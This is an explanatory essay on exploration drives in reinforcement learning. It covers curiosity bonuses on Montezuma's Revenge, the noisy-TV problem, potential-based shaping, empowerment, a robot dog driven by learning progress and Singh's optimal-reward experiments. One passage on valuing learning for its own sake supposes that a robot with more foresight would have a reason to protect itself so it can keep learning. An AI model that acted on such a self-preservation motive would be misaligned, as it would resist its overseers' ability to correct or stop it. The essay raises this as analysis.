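Go-Explore, which a team at Uber presented in 2018, used no curiosity bonus. It stored the places it had reached, chose one it had seldom visited, restored the game to that point and tried random actions from there. A second stage trained a network to reproduce the best routes. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) cites a score of 400,000 for it. But the method needed to save and reload the game at will, and its highest scores also relied on hand-coded information about rooms and keys.

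DeepMind went back to bonuses in 2020 with Agent57. The agent combined a bonus for novelty within a single playthrough with one for novelty over the whole of training, and learned how heavily to weigh them at different times. It was the first agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 games in a standard Atari set, including Montezuma's Revenge.

Agents have scored above the human average on Montezuma's Revenge since 2018. Researchers still use the game to test how little experience an agent needs. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes a bonus for learning progress, meaning improvement in the agent's predictions. With this bonus, agents reached meaningful scores within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

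In October 2026 Lintunen and Machado presented Wayfarer, which learns from a single copy of the game. It averaged 4,187 points, just under the human baseline, after 200 million frames, about a tenth as many as RND used. DreamerV3, a strong agent that trains in a learned model of the game and has no novelty bonus, averaged 1,829 points after the same number of frames.

In Wayfarer, one network chooses what to do and learns only from the game's points. Another learns ten skills, and its built-in drive is an internal reward for changing slowly varying features of the scene, such as where the character is on the map. The first network can choose a skill as if it were a single action, so a handful of choices can take the character to the key. Skills learned in the first room also worked in rooms the agent had never seen, where they let it use ropes and avoid skulls.

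The choosing network seems to use the skills as tools, relying on them less once they stop being useful. In Lintunen and Machado's analysis of one run, it strongly favored the skills just after the agent reached a new room and shifted toward ordinary actions as the room became familiar. A single run is limited evidence, though.

### Noisy televisions and dancing with skulls

In the well-known "noisy TV" problem, an agent that earns a bonus for failed predictions gets stuck on randomness from which it can learn nothing. If it watches a television showing static, it can never predict the next picture, so it keeps earning the bonus. The same happens if it can toss a coin.

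Montezuma's Revenge has its own version of the noisy TV problem. Researchers usually run the game with "sticky actions", which means the game sometimes repeats the agent's last action instead of carrying out the new one. Burda and colleagues tested an agent that earned a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen. It ended up going back and forth between two rooms, and averaged 400 points. Near the boundary between the rooms, sticky actions made it impossible to predict whether one more step would take the agent across, so its prediction errors stayed high.

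RND is less vulnerable to noise because the numbers it has to predict are always the same for a given screen. It isn't immune, though. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that a count-based bonus beat RND when more of the agent's choices had no effect. Another remedy is to reward the agent for learning progress, since its predictions of static never improve.

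RND has a different problem, which Burda and colleagues call "dancing with skulls". Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept seeking out danger. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, so the agent keeps getting an exploration bonus for them.

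This is close to a devaluation test. With no more points within reach, an agent that explored only for points would have gained nothing by continuing to seek risk. The RND agent continued because seeking risk directly earned it internal reward. But the test is imperfect, because points were still available in rooms the agent hadn't mastered.

The bonus also failed to produce a kind of exploration the game requires. The level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works once. The last two doors stand one behind the other, so a player has to save two keys for them by passing up two easier doors and the points they give. Burda and colleagues found that the RND bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost points, and that the agent rarely found this strategy.

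### Did bonuses help in other games?

Taïga and colleagues suspected that researchers were relying too much on one game. They tested the same strong learning program, Rainbow, with different bonuses. On Montezuma's Revenge, the bonuses made a huge difference. RND and two versions of the pseudo-count all averaged close to 5,000 after 200 million frames, so RND did no better than the older methods.

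On six other games known for rare rewards, the bonuses had no advantage over ε-greedy exploration, which clearly did better on one of them, Gravitar. Across 60 games, the bonuses raised some scores and lowered others by about as much. Retuning them on easier games didn't change this overall pattern, and neither did five times as much training on the hard games. The most consistent gains came from noisy networks, a method that adds random variation to the agent's parameters and uses no bonus.

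That seems to conflict with Burda and colleagues' results. On Venture, one of the same six games, their agent averaged 1,859 with RND and 0 without it. The most likely explanation is the underlying learning program. Taïga and colleagues point out that researchers had classified these games as hard because DQN failed at them, and that stronger programs now manage with ε-greedy exploration. A bonus can make up for a weak learner, and it helps less as the learner improves.

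Montezuma's Revenge is the exception, but it matters because few real tasks give rewards as often as the average Atari game. Lintunen and Machado also found that Wayfarer's skills helped more broadly on ten difficult games. With the skills, the median score relative to humans was 2.5 times as high after 100 million frames, though the mean rose by only about a fifth. The evidence supports using built-in drives when rewards are rare, but gives little reason to think that every capable agent needs one.

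### When a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers would like a bonus that helps an agent learn without changing what it should finally do. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues identified a kind that does this, known as potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the agent for changes in that score:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

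Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ the discount rate. Suppose room A has a potential of 0, room B has 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Walking from A to B gives a reward of $0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$. Walking back gives $0.9 \times 0 - 10 = -10$, which is $-9$ after discounting by one step, so the round trip adds up to zero. A plain bonus of 10 for every entry into B would instead reward the agent for walking in and out forever.

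The same cancellation holds for any route. Over $N$ steps the intermediate terms drop out:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^N \phi(s_N) - \phi(s_0)$$

The agent can't change the potential of its starting point. If the designer also sets the potential to zero wherever the game ends, the total added reward is the same for every policy, so the policy that earns the most points is still the best overall.

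Curiosity bonuses don't fit this form directly, because they depend on what the agent has already seen as well as where it is. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extend the idea by treating the agent's whole history $h$ as part of its state:

$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

They prove that such a bonus can't lure an ordinary reinforcement learner into a final policy that sacrifices real reward, provided that the potential never falls and has an upper limit. The number of different rooms visited so far is an example. It can only rise, and it stops at 24 on the first level. From then on, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the bonus is $0.99 \times 24 - 24 = -0.24$ at every step whatever the agent does, so it can't favor one action over another. (If the game can end early, the designer also has to make sure that dying doesn't let the agent escape this charge.)

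Lidayan and colleagues also explain why the noisy TV misleads agents. A bonus is useful when it tracks the value of information for the agent's decisions. Finding an empty corridor in a maze has some value because it narrows the search. Static produces many prediction errors, but no reward depends on it.

Even when a method is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, an agent may not find that policy. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three earlier policy-preserving methods on Montezuma's Revenge in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, and none of them beat plain RND. One method gives the agent bonuses during the game and subtracts them all on the last step. Another fades the bonus to zero over training.

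Forbes and colleagues' own method adjusts the bonus only when the bonus would change which action looks best for earning points. It did better than plain RND. Its guarantee assumes correct values for the actions, but in practice the agent must use its own estimates, which are least reliable in places it has not explored.

Potential-based shaping and RND's bonus also differ in the devaluation test. When the game's points are removed, every policy earns the same total from shaping, so a perfect maximiser would have no reason to explore further. RND agents without points still found most of the level. A designer who wants curiosity only as a means should therefore prefer shaping where it works, but on Montezuma's Revenge agents have often learned more easily from the bonus, even though it distorts their goal.

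### Exploration outside the reward

Every successful agent here needed something that made it try actions it had no evidence for. AlphaZero got this from its search, its noise and an opponent that improved with it, and Go-Explore got it from a list of places to return to. RND put it in the reward. Wayfarer put it in the reward for its skills and learned when to use them from the game's points alone. Rewarding novelty is one way to get exploration, but it isn't guaranteed to work, since there are proofs that policies maximising some drives fail to explore. Agents can also learn to explore simply because exploring earns more reward.

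AlphaZero's methods don't transfer easily to Montezuma's Revenge. AlphaZero has the exact rules of Go, so its search can try a strange move without risk, while an Atari agent has to touch the skull to find out what it does. Go also rewards one side in every game, however badly both play. Because of these advantages, AlphaZero's success is limited evidence for the 2021 hypothesis. It shows that a single task reward was enough for superhuman play in a game with known rules and a guaranteed winner.

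The source of an agent's exploration also affects how much of it remains after training. For its matches against other programs, AlphaZero stopped sampling its moves and played the one its search had visited most. Its designers could make that change without retraining the network because the network's forecasts were only about winning. An agent trained on points plus a novelty bonus has learned a policy for both, and it keeps that policy after the bonus is removed, until further training changes it.

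## Robots and agents rewarded for learning and for control

The designer of an agent for Montezuma's Revenge knows what the agent should end up doing, but someone building a household robot to last ten years can't foresee most of its tasks. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) argue in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* that such a robot might need thousands of skills, and that writing a separate reward for each is hopeless. Infants learn without a separate reward for each skill. They often ignore the toy an adult has chosen and play with keys or a magazine, and they pick up skills that prove useful later. The proposal is to have machines learn this way too, by rewarding them for getting better at any activity or for having control over any part of their environment.

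### Schmidhuber's curious agent

In 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent when its world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next, makes an error. As the model improves, the errors and the reward shrink, and the agent moves on to things it predicts less well. But truly random events stay unpredictable, so the agent can keep earning reward from them without learning anything, which is called the noisy TV problem.

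Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, therefore proposed a reward for improvement. A second network estimates how wrong the world model is likely to be in each situation. If $c_t$ is that estimate before the agent learns from its latest observation, and $c'_t$ the estimate afterwards, the reward is

$$r_t = r^{\text{task}}_t + (c_t - c'_t)$$

An agent rewarded for reducing its expected error receives 0.2 if trying an unfamiliar switch lowers that error from 0.5 to 0.3. Watching television static leaves the expected error at 0.5, so the agent receives no reward. It also receives no reward for flipping a switch it fully understands.

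Schmidhuber tested this in a small simulated world with 100 states, some of which reacted predictably and some at random. The error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the agent concentrated on places where it could still improve. But random exploration is a weak baseline, and the test didn't include the older agent that sought out errors. *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (Schmidhuber, 2026) still lists artificial curiosity among the methods for building self-improving AI.

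### A robot dog on a play mat

Learning progress is harder to measure on a real robot, which almost never meets exactly the same situation twice. Comparing its latest errors with those from a moment ago doesn't work, because the robot may have changed activities. If it stops fumbling with an object (average error 0.8) and stares at a wall (average error 0.1), its error drops by 0.7 although it has learned nothing. A robot rewarded for such drops would keep switching between activities.

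Oudeyer and colleagues solved this by comparing like with like. Their robot sorts its experiences into regions, which are groups of similar situations and actions, and splits a region in two when it fills up. Each region has its own predictor and its own record of errors. The reward for an action in region $n$ is the learning progress there:

$$L_n(t) = \bar{e}_n(t-15) - \bar{e}_n(t)$$

Here $\bar{e}_n(t)$ is the squared prediction error averaged over roughly the last 25 predictions in the region, and $t$ counts only predictions in that region. If this average falls from 0.30 to 0.18, the robot receives a reward of 0.12. Before each move, the robot lists some possible actions, finds the region each belongs to, and usually picks the action whose region has shown the most progress recently. It also takes some actions at random.

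In the first test, a simulated wheeled robot could make sounds that affected a toy. One range of sounds made the toy jump to the robot, another made it stand still, and a third made it move at random. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy. It began with the first range, where the distance was always about zero, then moved on to the second, where the distance depended on its wheel speeds. It largely avoided the third. It learned to predict the distance in the second range about 2.6 times faster than a robot acting at random.

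For the main experiment, Oudeyer and colleagues put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. The robot couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, crouch and bite, or swing a leg, and it chose the angles, depth and strength of these movements. Three yes-or-no sensors registered whether there was an object in view, something in its mouth, or something swinging in front of it. The robot had no information about how its movements and sensors were connected, and it got no reward for biting or hitting anything.

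In the run described in most detail, the robot moved at random for a while, then only turned its head. Next it bit in all directions, mostly at empty air, and after that it swung its leg without looking at the toy. It went back to looking, this time around one of the toys, which moved in and out of view. Then it bit the biteable toy repeatedly. Finally it hit the other toy while facing it, which let it detect the toy swinging.

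Each run on the physical robot took hours, so Oudeyer and colleagues built a simulation from several thousand recorded actions and ran it 200 times. In every run, the simulated robot went through a period of repeatedly biting the toy successfully, and in 78% of runs it did the same with hitting. The full sequence, with looking first and aimless attempts before aimed ones, appeared in 34% of runs.

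The order follows from how many settings each action takes. Looking takes two, biting three and hitting four, so predictions about the simpler actions usually improved first. The experimenters also supplied biting and hitting as ready-made movements, and let the toys come to rest before each new action. The reward contributed the timing, moving the robot on to harder activities without anyone having to plan the lessons, which is most of what Oudeyer and colleagues wanted from it.

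### Choosing goals for a language model

Oudeyer's group at Inria, the French computing research institute, has since applied learning progress to language models. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Flan-T5 with 248 million parameters, to act in a text world called Little-Zoo. Its goals range from picking up an object to growing a plant, a herbivore or a carnivore. Growing a lion takes a chain of steps that begins with watering a plant, so it's impossible in a scene without water. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible and only one in a thousand involved a carnivore, so an agent that picks goals at random wastes most of its practice.

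MAGELLAN estimates the model's current chance of success at each goal, $C_{\text{now}}(g)$, and compares it with an earlier estimate:

$$\text{LP}(g) = \left|\,C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{past}}(g)\,\right|$$

The agent practices a goal more often the more its success rate on that goal has changed, whether up or down. A rise from 20% to 35% scores 0.15, and so does a fall from 90% to 75%, which sends the agent back to skills it is forgetting. Impossible goals stay at zero. The agent can't try every goal often enough to measure its progress directly, so a second copy of the language model learns to estimate it. This copy learns to treat similar goals alike, so success at growing one plant raises the estimate for others.

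In an experiment with eight runs per method, MAGELLAN brought the agent to at least 90% success in every category of possible goals after 500,000 practice episodes. No other method did this without expert help. A version tracking each goal separately never mastered the carnivore goals. A version using expert-made groups of goals learned faster than MAGELLAN, mainly because the experts had put all the impossible goals in one group, which the agent could dismiss as a whole. Gaven and colleagues warn against applying the results to real-world learning because they used small models and a tightly controlled world.

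The robot dog is rewarded for learning progress itself, while the language model gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. Learning progress only determines which goal the model practices next, so the model has no built-in drive for learning. Choosing goals this way produces exploration without putting it in the reward, as the noise in AlphaZero's search does, but someone has to supply the list of goals.

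### Empowerment with two buttons

A drive for control needs a measure of control, and the best-known one comes from *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005). The paper points out that money, a chimpanzee's rank and the number of available moves in the board game Othello are all useful because they give their owner more options. Its companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, sums up the advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

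Empowerment is the most information that an agent's next $n$ actions could carry about what it observes afterwards:

$$\mathcal{E}_n = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;\, S_{t+n})$$

$A^n$ is the sequence of actions, $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading at the end, and $I$ is their mutual information. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the reading minus the uncertainty that remains once you know the actions. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The maximum is over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose its sequence of actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do rather than what it does.

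A box with two buttons and a lamp makes this concrete. Pressing each button half the time gives the maximum in every case here:

| What the lamp does | Uncertainty about the color (bits) | Uncertainty once you know the button (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left button gives red, right gives green | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always red | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red or green at random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The button's own color 90% of the time, the other color 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

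An agent that sought out prediction errors would keep watching the random lamp, but the lamp gives it no empowerment. More presses don't necessarily increase empowerment. If the lamp shows only the last press, two presses still give one bit, whereas a display that recorded both would give two. If a cloth covers the lamp, empowerment is zero even though the buttons still work. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) say the measure covers both an agent's control and its ability to sense that control.

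Klyubin and colleagues also calculated empowerment on a grid. An agent that can move one square at a time can reach 61 squares in five steps, so its empowerment is $\log_2 61 \approx 5.93$ bits. Near a box it can push, its empowerment is up to 7.79 bits, since it can also affect where the box ends up. Near a box it can't move, its empowerment is slightly less than 5.93 bits, because the box blocks some of its paths. A dead agent has zero empowerment, because all its actions have the same effect. An agent that maximized empowerment would therefore tend to avoid predators and stay near movable objects, even though its reward has no term for survival or resources.

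Empowerment resembles the power that Turner and colleagues defined, but it does not depend on reward. It counts only the outcomes an agent can bring about and tell apart. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a creature living in total darkness that can produce a flash and see it. Selection for empowerment would preserve both the flash and the eyes even if they had no other use.

### An alarm that the best policies don't check

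In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) asked whether an agent that perfectly maximized rewards like these would find things out. They imagined a machine with a display and an alarm that rings either once, after an unknown delay, or never. When the agent starts the machine, it makes a permanent choice to inspect or play. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then stays off. If it plays, it isn't told whether the alarm will ring, but the display keeps responding to its button presses with digits and random colors. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, and it can hear the alarm either way.

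Inspecting is better than playing for gathering evidence. An agent that inspected could use the known rule and some coin tosses to produce a record just like that of an agent that played. An agent that played can't do the reverse, because even after a million silent steps it can't tell an alarm that will never ring from one that will ring later. In the worst case, its answer is no better than chance, however long it waits.

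Three kinds of reward nevertheless favor playing:

- A count bonus pays for rarely seen symbols. In Viteri and colleagues' version, an agent that inspects sees almost nothing but zeros and can earn at most about 20.6 over 100 steps. An agent that keeps pressing one of the play buttons earns about 30. Whenever the designer adds up the bonus over a fixed period of 64 steps or more, every optimal policy skips the inspection.
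- A reward for surprise pays for the random colors forever, since knowing the rule doesn't make them predictable.
- Empowerment pays for the display because it works like the two-button lamp. The agent's choice of button determines part of what appears, which is worth one bit each time. After an inspection, the agent has no control over anything it can observe.

Rewards for information gain do better. They are given for changes in the agent's beliefs about which world it is in, so the display yields no reward. Viteri and colleagues assume a 50% chance that the alarm never rings, so inspecting yields one bit immediately. Inspecting and waiting both yield two bits on average in the end, but waiting yields them more slowly. An agent that discounts later rewards, or counts them only up to a deadline, will therefore inspect. Without discounting or a deadline, the reward favors neither choice.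 The Brier reward, which adds up the squared changes in the agent's beliefs, behaves the same way.

How the reward measures a change in belief also matters. For example, an agent might face four hidden coin tosses, where one action reveals all four at once and another reveals three of them one by one but never the fourth. If the reward adds up how far the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations moves, learning all four at once gives a reward of 1.875, while learning three separately gives 1 per toss, or 3 in total. The agent therefore gets more reward for learning less. Information gain avoids this mistake because it gives four bits for the first action and three for the second. Viteri and colleagues prove that when the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent rules none out in advance, the undiscounted totals of information gain and the Brier reward always favor a policy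 that gathers strictly better evidence.

Schmidhuber's reward for progress can also fail to steer an agent away from useless data. In a later version, the agent earns reward when it finds a shorter description of everything it has observed. Viteri and colleagues give this agent two buttons, one that reveals a fact about the world and one that shows the result of a meaningless coin toss. Both produce the same kind of data, so in one of the two possible wirings, some optimal policy presses the useless button. They leave open whether this would still happen if the agent knew in advance which worlds were possible.

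All these results concern policies that are exactly optimal for their reward. Viteri and colleagues didn't train any agents, and trained agents could do better or worse. A learner that tries both options over many restarts might gather the missing evidence before it settles on playing. The RND agents in Montezuma's Revenge found most of the rooms with a reward that has no guarantee of this kind. The alarm machine is also a deliberately awkward case, with a single irreversible choice and a display from which the agent can learn nothing more. It gives good reason to doubt that rewarding surprise or control is the same as rewarding discovery, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often the difference matters in practice.

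### When the means earns the reward

Klyubin and colleagues recommend control as a good rule of thumb for anyone who doesn't yet know what to do. Oudeyer and colleagues recommend learning because it builds skills for tasks that nobody can foresee. But neither formula contains a term for those later tasks, so training rewards control or learning as an end, although the designer wants it as a means. In the alarm machine, for example, the policy that maximizes empowerment gives up a real answer to keep a useless display responding.

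Whether a trained agent values learning or control for its own sake depends on what it has learned to do. The robot dog comes closest to valuing learning, because before each move it calculates its recent progress and usually picks the action with the most progress. But it looks only one step ahead, so it could not protect itself in order to go on learning. A robot with the same reward and more foresight would have a reason to protect itself, at least until it ran out of things to learn. The language model in Little-Zoo received no reward for progress, so its training gives little reason to expect that it values progress.

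A neural network trained on empowerment might learn to seek control in general, or it might learn only to stand next to boxes. Klyubin and colleagues note that if evolution selected agents for empowerment, the agents wouldn't need to know anything about it. An experimenter could test which of the two the network had learned by gluing a box to the floor in plain view. The box would now slightly reduce the agent's options, so an agent that values control should walk away from it, while one that had only learned to stand next to boxes would stay at first.

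## A simulated bird that eats more when it is not rewarded only for eating

Schmidhuber, Oudeyer and Klyubin each started with an idea of what a good drive would be and then built it. A designer without such an idea could treat the internal reward as a setting of the agent, like its learning rate, and search for the version that works best. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) formulates this search as a mathematical problem. Satinder Singh later co-wrote *Reward is enough*, and a conjecture from the earlier work may explain how he can hold both views.

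### The optimal reward problem

The search has two loops. In the inner loop, a learner spends one lifetime in a world that is new to it and trains on some internal reward. The designer then scores that lifetime by the real objective, such as the number of meals, and ignores how much internal reward the learner collected. In the outer loop, the designer repeats this for many internal rewards, with many fresh learners for each, and keeps the reward whose learners scored best on average:

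$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here $A$ is the learner, $\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of internal rewards to try, and $E$ is a world drawn from the distribution $P$. The history $h$ is everything that happens to the learner in its lifetime, and $F(h)$ is the designer's score for that history.

The task reward is one of the candidates, so the winner can't do worse than it, barring errors in the search. Only experiments can show whether another reward does better, and by how much. The answer depends on the learner as well as the world, since a reward that helps one learner may be useless to another.

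### Thirst, and boxes with nothing in them

In the 2009 experiment, an agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Its score counted only meals, but it couldn't eat while thirsty, and after each drink it had a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty again. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 internal rewards. Every reward that beat the best eating-only reward also penalized thirst. The best one subtracted 0.05 for each step the agent was both hungry and thirsty, and 0.01 for each step it was only hungry. Some other rewards made drinking so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

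A second experiment, which Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box held food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. In the harder version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000.

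The best of 54,000 reward functions gave 0.5 for eating with both boxes open and 0.3 for eating with one open. The penalty was 0.05 for most hungry steps but only 0.01 for a hungry step on which a box was opening, so opening a box raised the reward by 0.04 even if the box was empty. The agent spent the first half of its life running between the boxes and opening them, so it already knew the route when the food arrived. An agent with the best eating-only reward had to learn from step 10,000 onward that boxes lead to food. It also tended to wait beside an open box until it closed, which takes ten steps on average, although walking to the other box is usually quicker.

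The first half of this experiment resembles a devaluation test. The agent kept opening boxes for thousands of steps without ever having found food in one, so it was opening them for its own sake, even though the designer intended this only as a means to eating. The reward also had to be chosen carefully, because some rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time but produced agents that didn't stop to eat.

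### The bird in three corridors

The best-known experiment involves a simulated bird on a three-by-three grid. Each row is a dead-end corridor, and the bird can change rows only in the left column. A worm lies at the right end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird sees where it is and whether it is hungry, but it sees the worm only when they are on the same square.

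The bird learns a model of its world by counting how often each action has led to each result, and it plans as far ahead as it needs to. But it doesn't remember where it has already looked, and it plans as if what it sees now were all there is to know.

The internal reward has two parts:

$$R = \beta_E\,\phi_E + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

The first part rewards eating ($\phi_E$ is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise). The second rewards doing something the bird hasn't done lately. Here $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. An action it last took two steps ago scores 0.5, and one it last took 100 steps ago scores 0.99. Unlike most curiosity bonuses, this one never runs out, because the reward for an action rises again when the bird goes a long time without taking it.

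Singh and colleagues ran the bird for lifetimes of 10,000 steps. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ran it for 200,000 steps and added a bird that keeps track of where the worm could still be:

| Bird | Weight on eating, $\beta_E$ | Weight on neglected actions, $\beta_c$ | Worms in 10,000 steps | Worms per step over 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
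| Rewarded for eating alone | 1 | 0 | 1.09 | 0.0000086 |
| Acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 | 0.0060 |
| Best internal reward | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 | 0.0745 |
| Unbounded, remembers where it has looked | – | – | – | 0.1153 |

The bird rewarded for eating alone ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps. With the best internal reward, it ate one about every 13 steps, and the bird with a memory ate one about every 9. (The best internal reward gave a lower rate in the shorter lifetimes, about one worm every 24 steps, perhaps because early mistakes count for more in a short life.)

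### Why rewarding only eating does worse than chance

At first the bird rewarded for eating expects no reward anywhere, so all actions look equally good and it wanders at random. Eventually it finds a worm, say at the end of the top corridor, and eats it. Suppose it has walked into that square five times and found a worm once. Its model now gives a one-in-five chance of a worm each time it steps into that square.

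The bird therefore steps out and back in. But the next worm is always in a different corridor, and it stays there until the bird eats it. After 100 more empty visits, the bird's estimate of the chance of finding a worm has fallen to 1 in 105, but it never reaches zero. The bird has never found a worm at the other two ends, so its model predicts none there, and the bird keeps checking the one place where the worm can't be. Singh and colleagues say the model "hallucinates" food where the bird has found it before. The random bird doesn't act on such estimates, so it wanders into all three corridors and eats a worm about every 165 steps.

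Rewarding neglected actions stops the bird from looping. If the bird steps in and out of one square, it repeats each action every two steps and earns $0.989 \times 0.5 = 0.49$ per step. A tour of all three corridors takes 16 steps and repeats nothing on the way, so it earns $0.989 \times \tfrac{15}{16} = 0.93$ per step. The tour also takes the bird past every worm. The weight on eating can be small because it is needed mainly to make the bird eat a worm once it reaches one.

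The bird's model is as bad as before, and the bird still expects food in the wrong places. The drive works because it outweighs that mistake, which is probably why its weight has to be nearly seven times the weight on eating. In a devaluation test, this bird would almost certainly keep visiting the corridors after all the worms were gone.

### Looking eight steps ahead

Sorg and colleagues also tested a bird that could see the worm from anywhere but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. In the worst case, the bird is at the end of the top corridor and the worm is at the end of the bottom one. The bird needs six moves to reach the worm and one step to eat it, and the reward comes one step later, so it must plan eight steps ahead. From there, a bird that plans only five steps ahead finds no reward in any direction and moves at random.

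They searched for the best internal reward separately at each planning depth. With no planning, the reward made no difference because the bird acted at random anyway. At intermediate depths, a reward for neglected actions helped a great deal because it made the bird search systematically until the worm came within range. In some cases, it improved performance at least as much as two more steps of planning. With eight or more steps, it no longer helped because the bird rewarded only for eating already behaved perfectly.

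### Other limits call for other drives

In another of Sorg and colleagues' worlds, the direct route to the worm led through a dark room of two squares that the bird couldn't tell apart. The bird rewarded only for eating kept going in and out on the same side, expecting to sometimes come out on the other, and ate 0.0138 worms per step. The best internal reward also penalized the bird for being in places where its model kept making errors, with a weight of −0.963 against 0.267 for eating. With this reward, the bird took the long way around and ate 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 that the best possible bird that avoids the room would eat.

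That penalty is almost the opposite of the early curiosity rewards, which rewarded agents for prediction errors. In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) compares the penalty to anxiety. The penalty also helped in a different world, where a giant fan blew the bird away from the worm. With the weights from the dark room, the bird ate 0.0782 worms per step there, compared with 0.0335 when it was rewarded only for eating.

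The best reward can reverse the designer's preferences. Sorg's thesis describes an agent that can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry them to a pond and use them to catch fish, worth 1 each. Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps. If the agent lives for between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it has time to learn to fish but not enough time left to benefit, so the best internal reward favors eating worms and heavily penalizes eating fish. If it lives for 26,000 steps or more, the best reward penalizes eating worms, so that the agent saves them for bait, and rewards eating fish. An agent trained on the designer's values would settle for worms unless it lived for at least about 40,000 steps.

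Potential-based shaping can't provide drives like these, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. The bird without a memory can't represent that policy, however long it learns, so it needs a reward that changes its behavior permanently.

Sorg and colleagues built most of these worlds to expose one particular weakness, and they chose the possible drives with that weakness in mind. The exception was Acrobot, a standard problem in which a program swings a two-part arm until its tip is high enough. At nearly every setting, a reward for the height of the tip worked better than the usual penalty for each step. The experiments are good evidence that a suitable drive can make up for an agent's limit, but they don't show how easily a designer would find one for an agent whose weaknesses are unknown. Singh and colleagues, who found their own rewards by testing thousands of candidates, still endorse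 the usual advice to reward only the outcome, at least for people who write rewards by hand.

### Would an unlimited agent need drives?

Sorg and colleagues call an agent bounded if something limits how well it can pursue its reward, such as a short planning horizon, a poor memory or a crude model. They conjecture that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a separate internal reward, and that drives help less as agents become less limited. Sorg's thesis treats the first part as settled. The options open to an unbounded agent include every possible way of choosing actions from past experience, so they already include the best one, and changing the reward can't improve on it.

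The two sides do not contradict each other outright, because the 2021 hypothesis is about the best behavior for a reward, while the bird experiments are about getting a limited learner to behave well. Singh can consistently believe both that the task reward defines the right behavior and that a real agent should often train on something else, as the 2021 paper's footnote allows.

But the conjecture is true almost by definition, and it settles less than it seems to. An unbounded agent in this sense is the best possible agent for its particular world, so it behaves as if it already knew whatever could help. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that an agent that fully understood the world would do best by valuing only its number of descendants, but that evolution does better to make an agent without that understanding value eating and sex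 as well. Drives can therefore make up for missing knowledge as well as limited computing power. In the world of empty boxes, even an agent with unlimited computing power would not know to practice opening them unless it had some reason to expect food later.

The size of the world matters too. Planning eight steps ahead makes the bird unbounded because its world has only nine squares. Silver and colleagues' argument depends on a world so rich that no designer could foresee what the agent will face, and every agent is bounded in such a world. The richer the world, the more an agent gains by learning its abilities from reward, and the further it is from the point where, according to the conjecture, drives become useless.

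An advocate of task reward alone can still reasonably reply that memory helps a forgetful bird more than a drive does, since the bird with a memory ate 50% more worms than the bird with the best drive. A designer with a fixed budget has to choose between adding a drive and fixing the limitation it compensates for.

In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) compared the two options, counting the computing time needed to find the drive. One part of their agent planned its moves using an internal reward, and the other adjusted that reward to earn more task reward. In a small foraging world, this agent beat one that spent all its computing time planning for the task reward, but only with less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, planning further ahead worked better. In the board game Othello, learning the internal reward nearly doubled the computing time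 per move in one setting, but the agents that learned it still played better than conventional agents that used the same amount of time.

Bratman and colleagues' agent also makes the two sides harder to separate, because it learned its own drives from the task reward, the only reward it received from outside. If agents can do this well in general, a designer could supply a single reward and still get an agent that trains on several drives.

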